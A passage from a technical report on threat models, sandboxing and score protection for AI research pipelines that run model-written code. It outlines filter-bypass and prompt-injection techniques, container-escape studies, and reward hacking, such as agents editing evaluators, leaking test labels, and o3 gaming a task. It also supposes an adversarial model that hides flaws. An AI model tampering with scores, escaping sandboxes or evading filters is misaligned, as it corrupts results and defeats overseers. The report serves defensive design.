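Accounts of the protections also differ. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as taking place in a "controlled sandbox environment" with hard-coded time limits. Both accounts could be accurate if the team ran the system inside a container that was not part of the released code. A 2024 declaration listing the sandbox's settings would have resolved the discrepancy.

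The team recommended containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to a literature search service. Later pipelines do much of this. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) runs each experiment in a fresh container with 8 GB of memory and a time limit. By default, the container has network access while it installs packages and downloads data, but loses it before the experiment starts. The pipeline also rejects code that calls common functions for starting other programs. This check would probably have stopped the simplest version of the self-relaunching script.

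In *MuninAI* (2026), a framework for independent research groups, the harness chooses how to check code according to its programming language, and the model cannot decide whether its code goes into the sandbox. The stated reason is that the model's judgement would vary and that it would have an incentive to choose the option requiring the least work. Python code runs in the sandbox, C++ code is only compiled, and R code gets only an automatic scan for mistakes. The harness labels each result "executed", "compiled" or "linted" so that users do not mistake unrun R code for tested Python. "Executed" means only that the code ran without an error.

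### NanoResearch: an honest model with an open network

NanoResearch is a pipeline that retrieves abstracts from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers, uses them to propose research ideas, and runs model-written Python code. Its *Security & sandbox* page contains a full threat model. The developers assume that the AI model is "honest but unreliable". They do not expect it to send data out deliberately, but they think it might open network connections, write outside its folder, start endless loops or import forbidden packages. They also think that text planted in an abstract might coerce it.

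One project's threat model excludes "a malicious LLM with internet egress", meaning a model that works against the user and can send data out. Defending against that would take a stronger sandbox, which the developers plan to add.

The current sandbox blocks the model's files from being saved outside the workspace, caps memory at 2 GB and stops a program after 240 seconds. The other protections are weaker. The pipeline removes the settings that direct web traffic through a proxy (an intermediary server), but this has no effect on a machine that connects to the internet directly. A prompt lists the packages the model may import. The developers state that the sandbox does not block direct network connections, reading files outside the workspace, or starting further processes.

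These gaps make it impossible to keep a coerced model in scope while excluding a malicious one. Suppose a planted abstract leads the model to write an experiment that reads a private key from the user's home folder and sends it to an outside address. The sandbox blocks neither step. It would not stop a malicious model from doing the same, because it acts only on the program and the exclusion depends on the model's motive.

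The defences against coercion therefore have to work before the program is written. NanoResearch shortens each abstract to about 280 characters, tells the model not to copy retrieved content, and requires answers in JSON, a structured data format. These steps may make injection less likely, but the developers give no test results for them. An injected instruction can still fit into 280 characters, and a JSON field can still contain a harmful plan.

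The advice about secrets has a similar gap. The developers warn against running NanoResearch on a machine with secrets "that the local user shouldn't see". But the program runs with that user's permissions, so the most exposed secrets are the ones the user is allowed to see, such as their own access keys.

The developers published the list of what they do not block, so readers can find these problems. They also recommend running the code in a container without a network, which would close the direct route out whether the model is coerced or malicious.

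### The RePORT AI Portal: the model as the threat actor

The RePORT AI Portal lets a language model analyse health-study data after a separate step has removed patients' details. *Sandbox*, its developers' description of the protections, names the threat actor as "the LLM itself (or a user prompt-injecting it)". The protections are meant to stop model-written code from reading access keys or the raw study data, writing outside one output folder, using up the machine's resources, opening network connections, or getting around the checks in new ways.

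They say they do not defend against someone who already has command-line access to the machine, malicious versions of the packages they depend on, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. They also do not protect users' data from the users themselves.

The protection has two layers. The harness runs the code in a separate process that has no access to the keys and has limits on memory, computing time and the number of processes. Inside that process, checks allow the code to use only approved imports and restrict which files it can open.

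Automated tests correspond to the threats. They try to read the keys or forbidden files, write outside the folder, or use too much time or memory. Other tests confirm that ordinary analysis still works. The developers also report where the protections fail. On a Mac, the limits on memory and the number of processes have practically no effect, and the three tests that need Linux are visibly marked as skipped. Each change to the software automatically triggers all the tests on Linux.

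Even this declaration contains one overstatement. The developers write that either layer alone would block the main threat, code that steals secrets or writes where it shouldn't. That seems right for the access keys, since the new process never receives them. But process separation, as they describe it, does not stop code from reading the raw data or opening a connection. Those protections depend on the checks inside the process. The developers treat new ways around these checks as in scope, but they list stronger blocking of network access as future work.

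The portal also lets code run outside the sandbox by design. It saves successful programs so that users can repeat an analysis, and a helper runs them in the user's own Python session. The checks on the code apply again, but the separate process and its limits do not. A script that behaves differently the second time would do so with the user's permissions.

The developers handle later changes more carefully than most. Anyone who wants to allow another import has to explain why it is safe, add a test and submit the change for review. Without such a rule, people can allow imports one at a time for convenience until the declaration is no longer true.

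### Two short statements in research papers

A project can state its trust assumptions briefly and still be specific. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a kit for testing small coding agents on a local machine, built for a competition in which agents repair public Python software. Its threat model is three sentences long. Nguyen treats the agent's code as the adversary and expects it to try to open files that belong to the host or to other jobs, make network connections, use up the machine's resources, fake its own test result, or keep running after its job ends. The threat model excludes exploits against the kernel, the core of the operating system.

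This wording avoids NanoResearch's problem because it makes no claim about the model's motives. It also includes the score, because code that forges its own score can make a bad agent look good without damaging anything.

The kit's history shows how much such a statement can leave out. Nguyen tested seven versions with scripted attacks. The first version passed all 52 tests, but independent checks then found four serious weaknesses. The second eventually passed all 60 but had four more, and the third passed all 98 but had one. The final version passed 200, and the checks found no weakness of high or medium severity.

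All nine serious weaknesses involved something the host shared with the container, and none of the attacks broke out of the container itself. In the first version, the host installed the agent's package, which ran the agent's set-up script outside the container. In the third, the container had no network, but it could send requests to the model server, which would fetch web addresses named in them. The protection depended on both the installer and the model server, but the three-sentence statement lists neither as trusted.

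AI agents built the kit, and separate AI agents attacked it. A human owner approved the isolation and the release. Whether the attacking agents found flaws in the final version therefore depends partly on how well they searched.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) protect a developer's workspace from an agent's shell commands. They assume that the user's request is harmless, but that the agent may make mistakes, go beyond the request or follow planted instructions, and that files in the workspace may do more than their names suggest. For example, the same command for cleaning up and rebuilding a program might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

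The Caper system runs each command inside a container and records what it does. A second language model, the approver, reads a short report of the effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. The container has no outside network access because restoring it cannot retrieve data that has already been sent out.

Wu and colleagues explicitly list the approver, the mechanism for undoing changes, and the container's boundary as trusted. The approver is the weakest of the three. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which a careless agent would cause harm, 6.7% of runs with Caper still ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of the six other systems. Every shell command needs the approver's consent, so it probably approved many of the commands that caused harm. The approver also reads earlier tool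 output, which an outsider may have written, and its only stated protection is an instruction not to obey such text.

The table compares the declarations. Some entries under "Trusted parts" follow from how the system works, because the developers did not list them.

| Declaration | Adversary | Trusted parts | Exclusions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Faulty code; overt malice "highly unlikely" | The user's own sandbox | None stated | Users must switch execution on |
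| *Darwin Gödel Machine* and HyperAgents | The same, for "the models we use" | Containers and human overseers | None stated | Containers and human oversight |
| NanoResearch | An unreliable model that abstracts may coerce | The model's honesty | A malicious model with network access | File-path checks, memory and time limits, prompts |
| RePORT AI Portal (*Sandbox*) | The model, or a user who injects instructions | Packages at fixed versions; the host | Attackers with command-line access, malicious packages, side channels | Separate process, checks on code, automated tests |
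| Nguyen | The code that the agent writes | The kernel, host-side steps, the model server | Kernel exploits | A container for each job, no network, scripted attacks |
| Wu and colleagues | An agent that errs, oversteps or follows planted text; misleading files | The approver, the undo mechanism, the container | None stated; covers shell commands only | Trial run, approval, undo |

### What large developers must state

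The companies that train the most capable models also state publicly whom they defend against. These statements mostly concern theft of model weights, but some of the newer duties cover the companies' own research pipelines.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain capability level. The standard covered attacks by activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded attacks by both state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

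The same version widened the insider exclusion to cover "sophisticated" insiders as well as those working for a state. An insider counted as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Readers then disagreed about whether "insider" included staff at the cloud companies that host the weights. One critic estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, and the narrow one 50 to 100. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so citations of the list need to include the version.

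The list in version 2.2 did not include the model itself as a threat actor. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their protections should withstand, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others they expect. The code's provisions on insider threats also cover the model itself, in case it copies itself out of the company's systems or sabotages work.

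California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, such as the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send regular summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These requirements can apply to a pipeline in which a company's model writes and runs research code. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so a deleted dataset or a forged score would rarely qualify.

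These duties make companies say more about who might do harm than about which components they rely on. SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents for security reasons. So an outsider may learn less about a large developer's sandbox than about NanoResearch's, even though the developer has probably analysed its own in much more depth.

### What a usable declaration contains

A declaration is usable if someone who did not write it can find out whether it still holds and what happens if it does not. For the leaf pipeline, this would require the following:

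- The assets include the score and the hidden labels as well as the machine. The HumanEval warning covers only the host and network, so it offers no protection against a leaked answer key.
- The adversary is any script that the generator could submit, with a list of what the script may attempt. The laboratory can add its view of the generator's motives, but no protection should depend on that view unless the declaration says so.
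- The trusted parts include everything that handles the script's output outside the sandbox, such as the program that copies the trained classifier to the evaluator, and the staff who can change the settings.
- Each exclusion comes with a check that no case in scope can lead to the same harm. If the laboratory excludes a malicious generator but includes planted text, it has to show that planted text cannot make the generator do what a malicious one would.
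- Each protection is linked to the mechanism that enforces it and to a test, with the operating system on which the test passed. An instruction in a prompt goes in a separate list from a limit that the operating system imposes.
- The declaration names the model, its tools and the date, and specifies which changes require a review. If the laboratory replaces the generator with a newer model or gives it web access, someone has to confirm each assumption again before the next weekend's run.

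## How does the declaration determine the controls a pipeline needs?

A laboratory can write down how its controls follow from its declaration. It sets an objective for each harmful behaviour in scope, then at least one control for each objective. The most formal version of this method is in Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. A research group can use the same structure without applying for an evaluation.

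### The chain from threat to requirement

The standard begins with statements of threats, policies and assumptions. A threat is an adverse action by an agent on an asset, and agents can be accidents as well as hackers. A policy is a rule imposed by the organisation or the law, such as a ban on uploading the leaf photographs. An assumption is a statement about the product's surroundings that evaluators take as true, such as that users have had training.

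Authors then write objectives, which are plain-language statements of what should hold. Some objectives apply to the product and others to its surroundings. Those for the product become requirements: functional requirements describe what the product does, and assurance requirements describe how evaluators gain confidence that it does so. For the leaf pipeline, one chain might look like this:

- **Threat:** a training script reads the hidden test labels.
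- **Objective:** no script can read the labels, whatever code it contains.
- **Functional requirement:** the operating system refuses the script's account any access to the label storage.
- **Assurance requirement:** before each weekend's run, a test script tries to read the labels, and the run starts only if the attempt fails.

Each link needs a tracing and a justification. The tracing shows that every threat has at least one objective and that every objective answers a threat, policy or assumption. An objective that answers none of these is "spurious". The justification explains why achieving the objectives would counter the threat. A laboratory needs both, because a tracing can look complete even when a control does nothing about the threat it is matched to. For example, someone could match the threat that a script reads leftover labels to a control that closes the network. The table would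 have no gap, but anyone who tries to write the justification will notice that the script can read the labels without a network.

Evaluators never test assumptions, so the standard allows assumptions only about the product's surroundings, not about its own behaviour. A laboratory that counts the generator as part of the system under evaluation therefore can't assume that the generator is honest. It could instead place the generator in the surroundings, where the standard puts third-party components that nobody can evaluate, but it would then have to state as an objective that the generator works as intended. NanoResearch excludes a malicious model, which amounts to this choice. The choice is legitimate, but it makes the model a trusted component.

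The standard does not help a laboratory choose which threats to declare. It treats the security problem as "axiomatic" and states that the value of an evaluation depends strongly on how well that problem is defined. A laboratory that leaves forged scores out of its threats can complete every later step correctly and still keep bad scripts.

### Five steps for the leaf pipeline

**The laboratory lists the pairs of behaviour and asset.** Each of the leaf pipeline's five assets faces three kinds of harm (reading, changing and blocking use), which makes fifteen pairs. The laboratory can cross out a pair if it gives a reason. For instance, reading the score is harmless because the harness reports it after every cycle. Lecture slides from UT Austin include a similar exercise for a program that grades students' code. A submission might steal the grader's keys, rewrite the tests so that they all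 pass, starve other grading jobs of resources, or start a process that outlives the grading run. The last does not fit any of the fifteen pairs, because a process left running could reach any of the assets later, so the laboratory should add it as a separate line.

Each pair should have an objective that names an outcome, such as "no script can change another user's files". The laboratory would meet an objective such as "scripts run in a container" even if someone had made the host's whole disk available inside the container.

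**Each objective needs at least one control and a written explanation of why its controls are enough.** According to Common Criteria, countering a threat can mean removing it, diminishing it, or mitigating its effects. For an objective about protecting other people's data on the shared GPU machine, moving the pipeline to a machine without other users removes the threat. Letting scripts write to only one folder diminishes the threat, and making backups mitigates its effects.

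**The declaration should record every trust assumption as a condition that someone must keep true.** The assumption that nobody copies the hidden labels into a readable folder needs an owner, perhaps the person who manages the data, and a check, such as an automatic search of those folders before each run. For example, Aegis OS (Zhao, 2026) confines coding agents, but its guarantees hold only if the agent's built-in file and shell tools are switched off or intercepted. Otherwise the agent can bypass it. That setting belongs to a different program, so an update or a hurried user could easily undo it.

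The laboratory should write down the residual risk, which comes partly from the exclusions and partly from controls that only diminish or mitigate a threat. For example, a nightly backup can leave up to a day's work unprotected. The laboratory should name the person who accepts each remaining risk, since that person may be the only one who knows how much losing a day's work would matter.

### The controls that each assumption adds

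The table applies the method to the leaf pipeline under four assumptions about its generator.

| Assumption | Behaviour and asset in scope | Objective | Controls added | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | A clean-up step deletes a colleague's data; a runaway script fills the shared disk | No mistake causes a loss that the laboratory cannot reverse, or stops other people's work | Limits on memory, disk, processes and time; one writable folder; backups | Work since the last backup; wrong results that look right |
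| Manipulable | Planted text leads to a script that sends access keys or photographs away | No script can obtain a key or contact an outside address | No credentials in the sandbox; closed network; packages from a fixed local copy | Planted text can still spoil the research itself |
| Score-seeking | A script reads leftover labels or changes the evaluator | A script can affect the score only through its classifier's answers | Evaluator and labels on a machine the agent cannot reach; only a list of answers crosses over | The winner may partly owe its score to luck |
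| Adversarial | The classifier hides cases of one disease; a script attacks the sandbox | No result enters use on the generator's word alone; an attack on the sandbox stays contained | Independent re-runs on fresh photographs; stronger isolation; human review of what is kept | Flaws that the tests and reviewers miss; attacks on the isolation itself |

A laboratory that makes all four assumptions needs the controls in all four rows. A laboratory that worries only about mistakes and score-seeking can leave the network open, but it should list leaked keys as a residual risk.

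The re-runs in the last row have to measure more than the overall score. Suppose one disease accounts for 20 of the 2,000 test photographs, and an adversarial generator delivers a classifier that labels all 20 as healthy. The overall score falls by at most one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance when the standard error is about 0.67 points. If the re-run reports accuracy for each disease separately, the flaw shows up as 0 correct out of 20. A person reviewing the script might also find the flaw, but only if they understand the code well enough to spot a deliberately hidden condition.

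Changing a single assumption can make one control necessary and another useless. Suppose a laboratory assumes only that its generator is unreliable, and relies on a filter that rejects any script containing a command to delete folders. The filter works reasonably well because a command written by mistake is unlikely to be disguised. If the laboratory then gives the generator web access, it must also assume that the generator is manipulable. An outsider's text can now supply a disguised version of the command, so the laboratory can no longer rely on the filter. A closed network, which did little about mistaken deletions, becomes necessary because a script may now contain code that sends the access keys to an outsider.

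NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a filter that failed in this way. The company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, examined an analytics tool that turned users' questions into Python code. A third-party library filtered the code before running it. The team got around the filter by calling functions from unapproved libraries that the approved libraries had imported, and by encoding the names of forbidden functions. They could then run any command on the machine. NVIDIA still recommends filters as an extra layer, but says only isolation provides a reliable boundary.

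A laboratory can also test whether each control stops the threat it is traced to. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao ran 80 attacks in eight categories. All of them succeeded without the system's protections and none succeeded with them. When Zhao switched off the components one at a time, the category of attack each was meant to stop became possible again. This is good evidence that no component is redundant against those attacks, but weaker evidence that the set of components is complete, because Zhao both designed the defences and chose the attacks.

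### How strong the isolation has to be

The types of isolation differ mainly in what separates the running code from the kernel. Programs use the kernel to open files, start processes and send data. An attacker who takes control of the kernel controls everything on the machine.

| Isolation | What it does | What the laboratory trusts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel restricts which files, networks and resources a program can use | The host's kernel and the list of rules | A missing rule or a flaw in the kernel |
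| Container | Combines such limits and gives the program its own view of files and network | The same kernel, the container software and its settings | Excessive permissions or a flaw in the kernel |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program answers the code's requests in place of the host's kernel | That program, and the kernel for the few requests it passes on | A flaw in how the program imitates a kernel |
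| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The code has its own kernel, and a hypervisor separates it from the host | The hypervisor and the processor | A flaw in the hypervisor, or secrets leaking through shared hardware |
| Separate hardware | The code has a machine to itself | The connections between machines, and whoever moves the results | An open connection or a harmful file that someone copies back |

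Process limits are usually enough for an unreliable generator, because its mistakes rarely amount to an attack on the kernel. A score-seeking generator needs a stronger barrier only if something outside the sandbox would raise its score, so moving the labels to another machine may be easier than strengthening the sandbox. For a manipulable generator, the laboratory has to consider the outsider's skill as well as the model's, because planted text can contain a complete attack.

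An adversarial generator requires isolation that can withstand a deliberate search for flaws. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested whether models could break out of containers when told to. The researchers introduced a known weakness into each container and ran the container inside a virtual machine that would hold the model if it escaped. The first models tested escaped easily through common configuration mistakes but failed on the hardest tasks. Within about two months, the researchers updated the paper because Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model from Anthropic, had solved every task at least once.

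These results show that a laboratory relying on containers also relies on whoever configures and patches them. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary from the government institute that ran the study with Oxford, notes that mistakes in this work arise easily in research tools and fast-moving prototypes. Every container in the test had a weakness, so the results do not show that a patched and carefully configured container will fail. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker, the most widely used container system, as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that hypervisor isolation should be the minimum, with a container inside it. But they excluded attacks on hypervisors from their study, so it provides no evidence of how well that barrier would hold.

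Stronger isolation also does not protect secrets that are already inside the sandbox. Cohen and Fogel point out in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (2026) that a microVM containing cloud access keys is hardly safer than a container with the same keys. They recommend asking what the sandbox contains as well as what it is meant to keep out.

Anthropic's products show how one company's declarations can lead to different designs for similar models. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three of them:

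- The chat service at claude.ai runs code on the company's own servers, so the main assets are those servers and the data of other customers. It uses gVisor containers that last for one session.
- Claude Code works on a developer's machine. The company assumed that developers could judge commands and first relied on asking them for permission, then added process limits and closed the network by default.
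- Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge commands. Its code runs in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has selected, and the user's credentials stay outside.

The second and third designs differ because of an assumption about the person at the keyboard. A research pipeline that runs over a weekend has nobody at the keyboard, so it can rely on approvals only if it stops and waits for them.

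The leaf pipeline's need for a GPU creates a further problem. *Isolation Levels*, documentation for a platform on which the non-profit METR tests AI models, states that none of the platform's stronger sandboxes can give code access to a GPU. Users can make an exception, but the GPU part of the task then runs in an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel. To compensate, METR suggests blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approvals or using dedicated machines. In the leaf pipeline, a dedicated GPU machine would keep other people's data out of reach, so an escape would expose less. The laboratory could still run the steps that don't need a GPU, such as installing packages, in a stronger sandbox.

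### Choosing isolation by type of risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, which means running code that the models write. Its open-source software for this is called Inspect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
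- Host isolation prevents it from escaping to, or damaging, the machine underneath.
- Network isolation controls which outside systems it can contact.

Separating the axes lets a laboratory match the strength of each one to the threat. The leaf pipeline needs strict network isolation if planted text is in scope, even if the generator is very poor at attacking a sandbox. If the laboratory uses a disposable machine with no network, it might accept weak host isolation, but it would have to check that nothing of value remained on the machine.

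Of the toolkit's three plug-ins, Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes handles larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so a model that damages the sandbox does not automatically control the harness. When UK AISI released the toolkit, it named accidental damage as its main concern, although it was also running tests in which models deliberately tried to escape. At UK AISI, the senior person responsible for a test and the technical lead agree on the measures case by case. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026) keeps the principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

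Choosing a plug-in leaves several controls unsettled. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the software's current documentation, explains that Inspect closes the network when it writes the Docker configuration. But a user's own configuration replaces the automatic one, and Docker allows outgoing internet access by default. A researcher who writes a configuration file just to raise the memory limit can therefore open the network without noticing. The documentation also leaves security updates to the user and warns against relying on a restricted user account to contain an adversarial model, which may obtain full rights inside its container. The declaration should list each of these as a condition and name who is responsible for it.

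Network isolation may also fail to cut the generator off from the web. The sandbox controls where the scripts can connect, but some model suppliers run web search on their own servers. METR advises users to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access. In the leaf pipeline, the GPU machine could be fully offline while the generator reads a planted web page through its supplier's search tool. The laboratory would have to block both the scripts' network access and the search tool before claiming that outsiders cannot reach the generator.

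### Testing the phrase "highly unlikely"

A project that excludes malicious behaviour as "highly unlikely" is making a claim about probability, and the claim depends on the number of runs. If each run has a probability *p* of a harmful event, it passes without one with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *N* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one event is therefore

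1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, which many people would call highly unlikely. The chance of at least one event is about 2% over a weekend of 200 scripts and about 95% over 30,000 scripts. The leaf pipeline would take 150 weekends to run 30,000 scripts, but fifty laboratories using the same software would run that many in three.

To keep the chance of an event below 1% over 30,000 runs, *p* would have to be about 1 in 3 million. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would see no event in 30,000 runs only about 5% of the time, so it needs about 30,000 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000. For 1 in 3 million, it would need about 9 million clean runs, all under conditions like those of real use.

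The size of the harm matters too. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening per run, a laboratory should expect three in 30,000 runs. It can tolerate three deleted temporary folders, but perhaps not three leaks of confidential data. A usable exclusion would therefore state the probability per run, the number of runs it covers and the worst harm from a single event.

Real runs are seldom independent. Suppose harmful scripts appear only when the generator's notes contain a certain planted line. The line is present in one weekend out of 1,000, and in that weekend 10% of the scripts are harmful. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of seeing at least one harmful script over 150 weekends falls from 95% with independent runs to about 14%. When harmful scripts do appear, there are about twenty in the same weekend, and a backup or reviewer that could handle one may not cope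 with twenty.

Anthropic reports figures that fit this pattern. In a test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would be about 9.5%, though this comparison is rough because the first figure is rounded and the attackers could adapt their attempts. But in a separate exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that hid an instruction to steal access keys. When the company repeated that prompt 25 times, the theft succeeded 24 times. The average success rate over many prompts is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a laboratory that receives a prompt that works.

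The probability can also rise as a run continues. The generator may try another route after a blocked attempt, and a harmful script that scores well becomes the starting point for later ones. Marchand and colleagues found that models crashed their own sandboxes in very long runs but not in the shorter ones. They attribute this to a small risk at each step that adds up, though the newer models in the long runs also attempted more destructive attacks.

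The formula does not help against an adversarial generator that chooses when to misbehave. Such a generator could behave well for 29,999 runs and then misbehave on the next because that run appears to matter more. The laboratory's long record of good behaviour would be accurate but would not have predicted the failure.

### What it costs to put too much in scope

Controls take computing time, money and attention, so a laboratory has reason not to assume every possible threat. Human review of all 200 scripts at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours. If the harness keeps 15 of them, reviewing only those takes 75 minutes. Repeating every training run would double the GPU bill, while repeating only the runs from those 15 scripts would add 7.5%. The laboratory can skip the other 185 scripts because its objective concerns results that enter use, and it throws those scripts away. It could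 not skip them if the objective concerned what scripts do to the machine while they run.

Isolation can slow some kinds of work far more than others. In one measurement by METR, a loop that only started programs, one after another, started about 35 a second in a virtual machine that waited for each start to be recorded, and about 410 a second in one that did not wait. With 64 such loops running at once, there was no difference between the two. The delay would barely affect a training script that starts once and computes for an hour, but compiling thousands of small files one by one might become impractical.

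Some research cannot run under strict settings. At its strict level, METR's platform rejects tasks that require internet access unless the user has allowed it, tasks that add new test cases as they run, and tests in which a person does the work instead of a model. Researchers who need those tasks have to accept weaker isolation or give up the experiment. A laboratory that required the strict level for everything would learn less about how models behave where people use them.

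Strong isolation also removed some protections that Anthropic's customers already had. Their security teams use software that monitors programs on each computer, but it could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control program outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

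Controls that depend on human attention can become less effective as the laboratory adds more of them. Zhao found that asking permission for each risky action interrupted 45–57% of an agent's tool calls in benchmark tasks. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of such requests, and Anthropic observed that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. Some developers switch the requests off. A declaration that requires human approval for every command can therefore lead to less effective review than one that asks a person to look at fifteen scripts on Monday morning.

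## What protects the score from the code being scored?

In the leaf pipeline, the score decides which script survives, so a false score does damage even if the sandbox holds and no key or photograph leaves the laboratory. If the script from cycle 30 gets a false 100%, no correctly scored script can beat it. The harness therefore restores the bad script after each of the remaining 170 cycles, and the generator keeps editing it for the rest of the weekend. On Monday the staff find that the classifier does not work, although the machine is undamaged and the network log is clean.

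Most faulty programs eventually fail while someone is using them. A research pipeline can run hundreds of cycles before anyone uses a result, and until then the score may be the only evidence of quality.

### Tampering, leakage and weak tests

Evaluator tampering means changing the program that computes or reports the score, as when a generated script alters the step that counts correct answers. Leakage means the training code obtains the held-out answers, for example by finding labels an earlier run left in a temporary folder. Designers who assume that the model writing the code will optimize for the score expect both.

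A weak test can produce a misleading score even when the evaluator is intact, the labels stay secret, and the generator does what the laboratory asked. Suppose every photograph of one disease, including those in the hidden test set, came from the same greenhouse, where the leaves lay on a blue bench. A classifier that recognises blue benches would do well on those test photographs even if it cannot recognise the disease.

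NIST, the US standards agency, says scoring functions must capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming. These requirements need separate work, because locking the scoring code doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing, and better data doesn't stop scripts from editing it.

### An experiment with four levels of protection

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured tampering and leakage separately on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and judging whether sentences are positive or negative. In each episode, a program copied the task into a fresh workspace, applied the agent's edits, ran the training and evaluation, and logged which files the code opened. The program then compared the reported score with a reference score.

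Each episode ran under one of four regimes. In "mutable", the agent could edit the evaluator, and the training code could read the test data. In "evalhashlock", the score came from a clean copy of the evaluator outside the workspace. In "train_deny", the training code could not open the test data. The "full_locked" regime combined both protections.

Two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, drove the agents. For each model and regime, Atinafu and Cohen ran 120 episodes with scripted attacks, 120 with a control agent that changed nothing, and 240 with two ordinary agents. That makes 3,840 episodes in all. The scripted attacks tried both tampering and leakage every time:

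| Regime | Source of the score | Can training code read the test data? | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | Evaluator in the workspace | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| evalhashlock | Clean copy outside | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| train_deny | Evaluator in the workspace | No | 100% | 0% |
| full_locked | Clean copy outside | No | 0% | 0% |

Closing only one route gives a laboratory no protection against an attacker who can use either. The results were the same for both models, as expected when a script chooses the attack.

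The zeros for tampering follow from the design, because the locked regimes ignore whatever the workspace's evaluator reports. The zeros for leakage depend on a check inside the running process. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their logging can miss files opened by programs that the process starts, and they exclude attacks on the operating system. Keeping the labels on another machine would give the leaf pipeline stronger protection against leakage.

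A laboratory shouldn't treat every mismatch between reported and reference scores as cheating. In the mutable regime, the two scores disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, although the control agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive and called an episode compromised only when they had direct evidence of an edit or a forbidden read. Under that rule, they had no false alarms in any regime.

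### How often ordinary agents tried

The two ordinary agents were told to improve the score, with no suggestion of tampering. They altered the evaluator in about half of the episodes, but their training code never opened the test data. In the two regimes that used the workspace's evaluator, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score.

The rate of 0.5 may reflect one agent's behavior more than that of agents in general. Each of the two agents contributed half of the episodes, and the paper does not report their rates separately. If one agent edited the evaluator every time and the other never did, the combined rate would be 0.5. The paper gives the same rate for both language models, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

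The definition of an attempt is also broad, since any edit to the evaluation script counts. TinyLlama has about 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 about 7 billion, so both are far weaker than the models a laboratory would choose for research in 2026. A weak model might edit the evaluator because it mistakes it for the file it should improve, and might leave the test data alone because it never looks there. A stronger model could make fewer accidental edits and find more ways to tamper with the score. The rates for ordinary agents are therefore a poor forecast for stronger models. The scripted results apply better to stronger models because they depend on which files the code can reach.

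A small replication with a stronger model also found frequent gaming. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o3 gamed a training-optimisation task in 10 of 10 runs, as judged by a language model. Clearer instructions did not help. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to 3 of 10. Such a warning is easy to add, but a laboratory that relied on it would still have kept some false results.

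Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by about 25–31% with the ordinary agents, but full locking added only about 2% with the control agent. Atinafu and Cohen explain that ordinary agents trigger more evaluations, each with extra checks. At 25–31%, a weekend that fit 200 cycles would fit 153 to 160. The leaf pipeline would probably lose fewer, since comparing 2,000 answers with their labels takes little time next to training a classifier.

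### What a separate evaluator removes

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a test run earned its score within the rules. In its threat model, the adversary is the tested agent and any untrusted code it runs. The adversary can issue any command, edit files, use tools, learn from feedback, and exploit mistakes in how people packaged the task.

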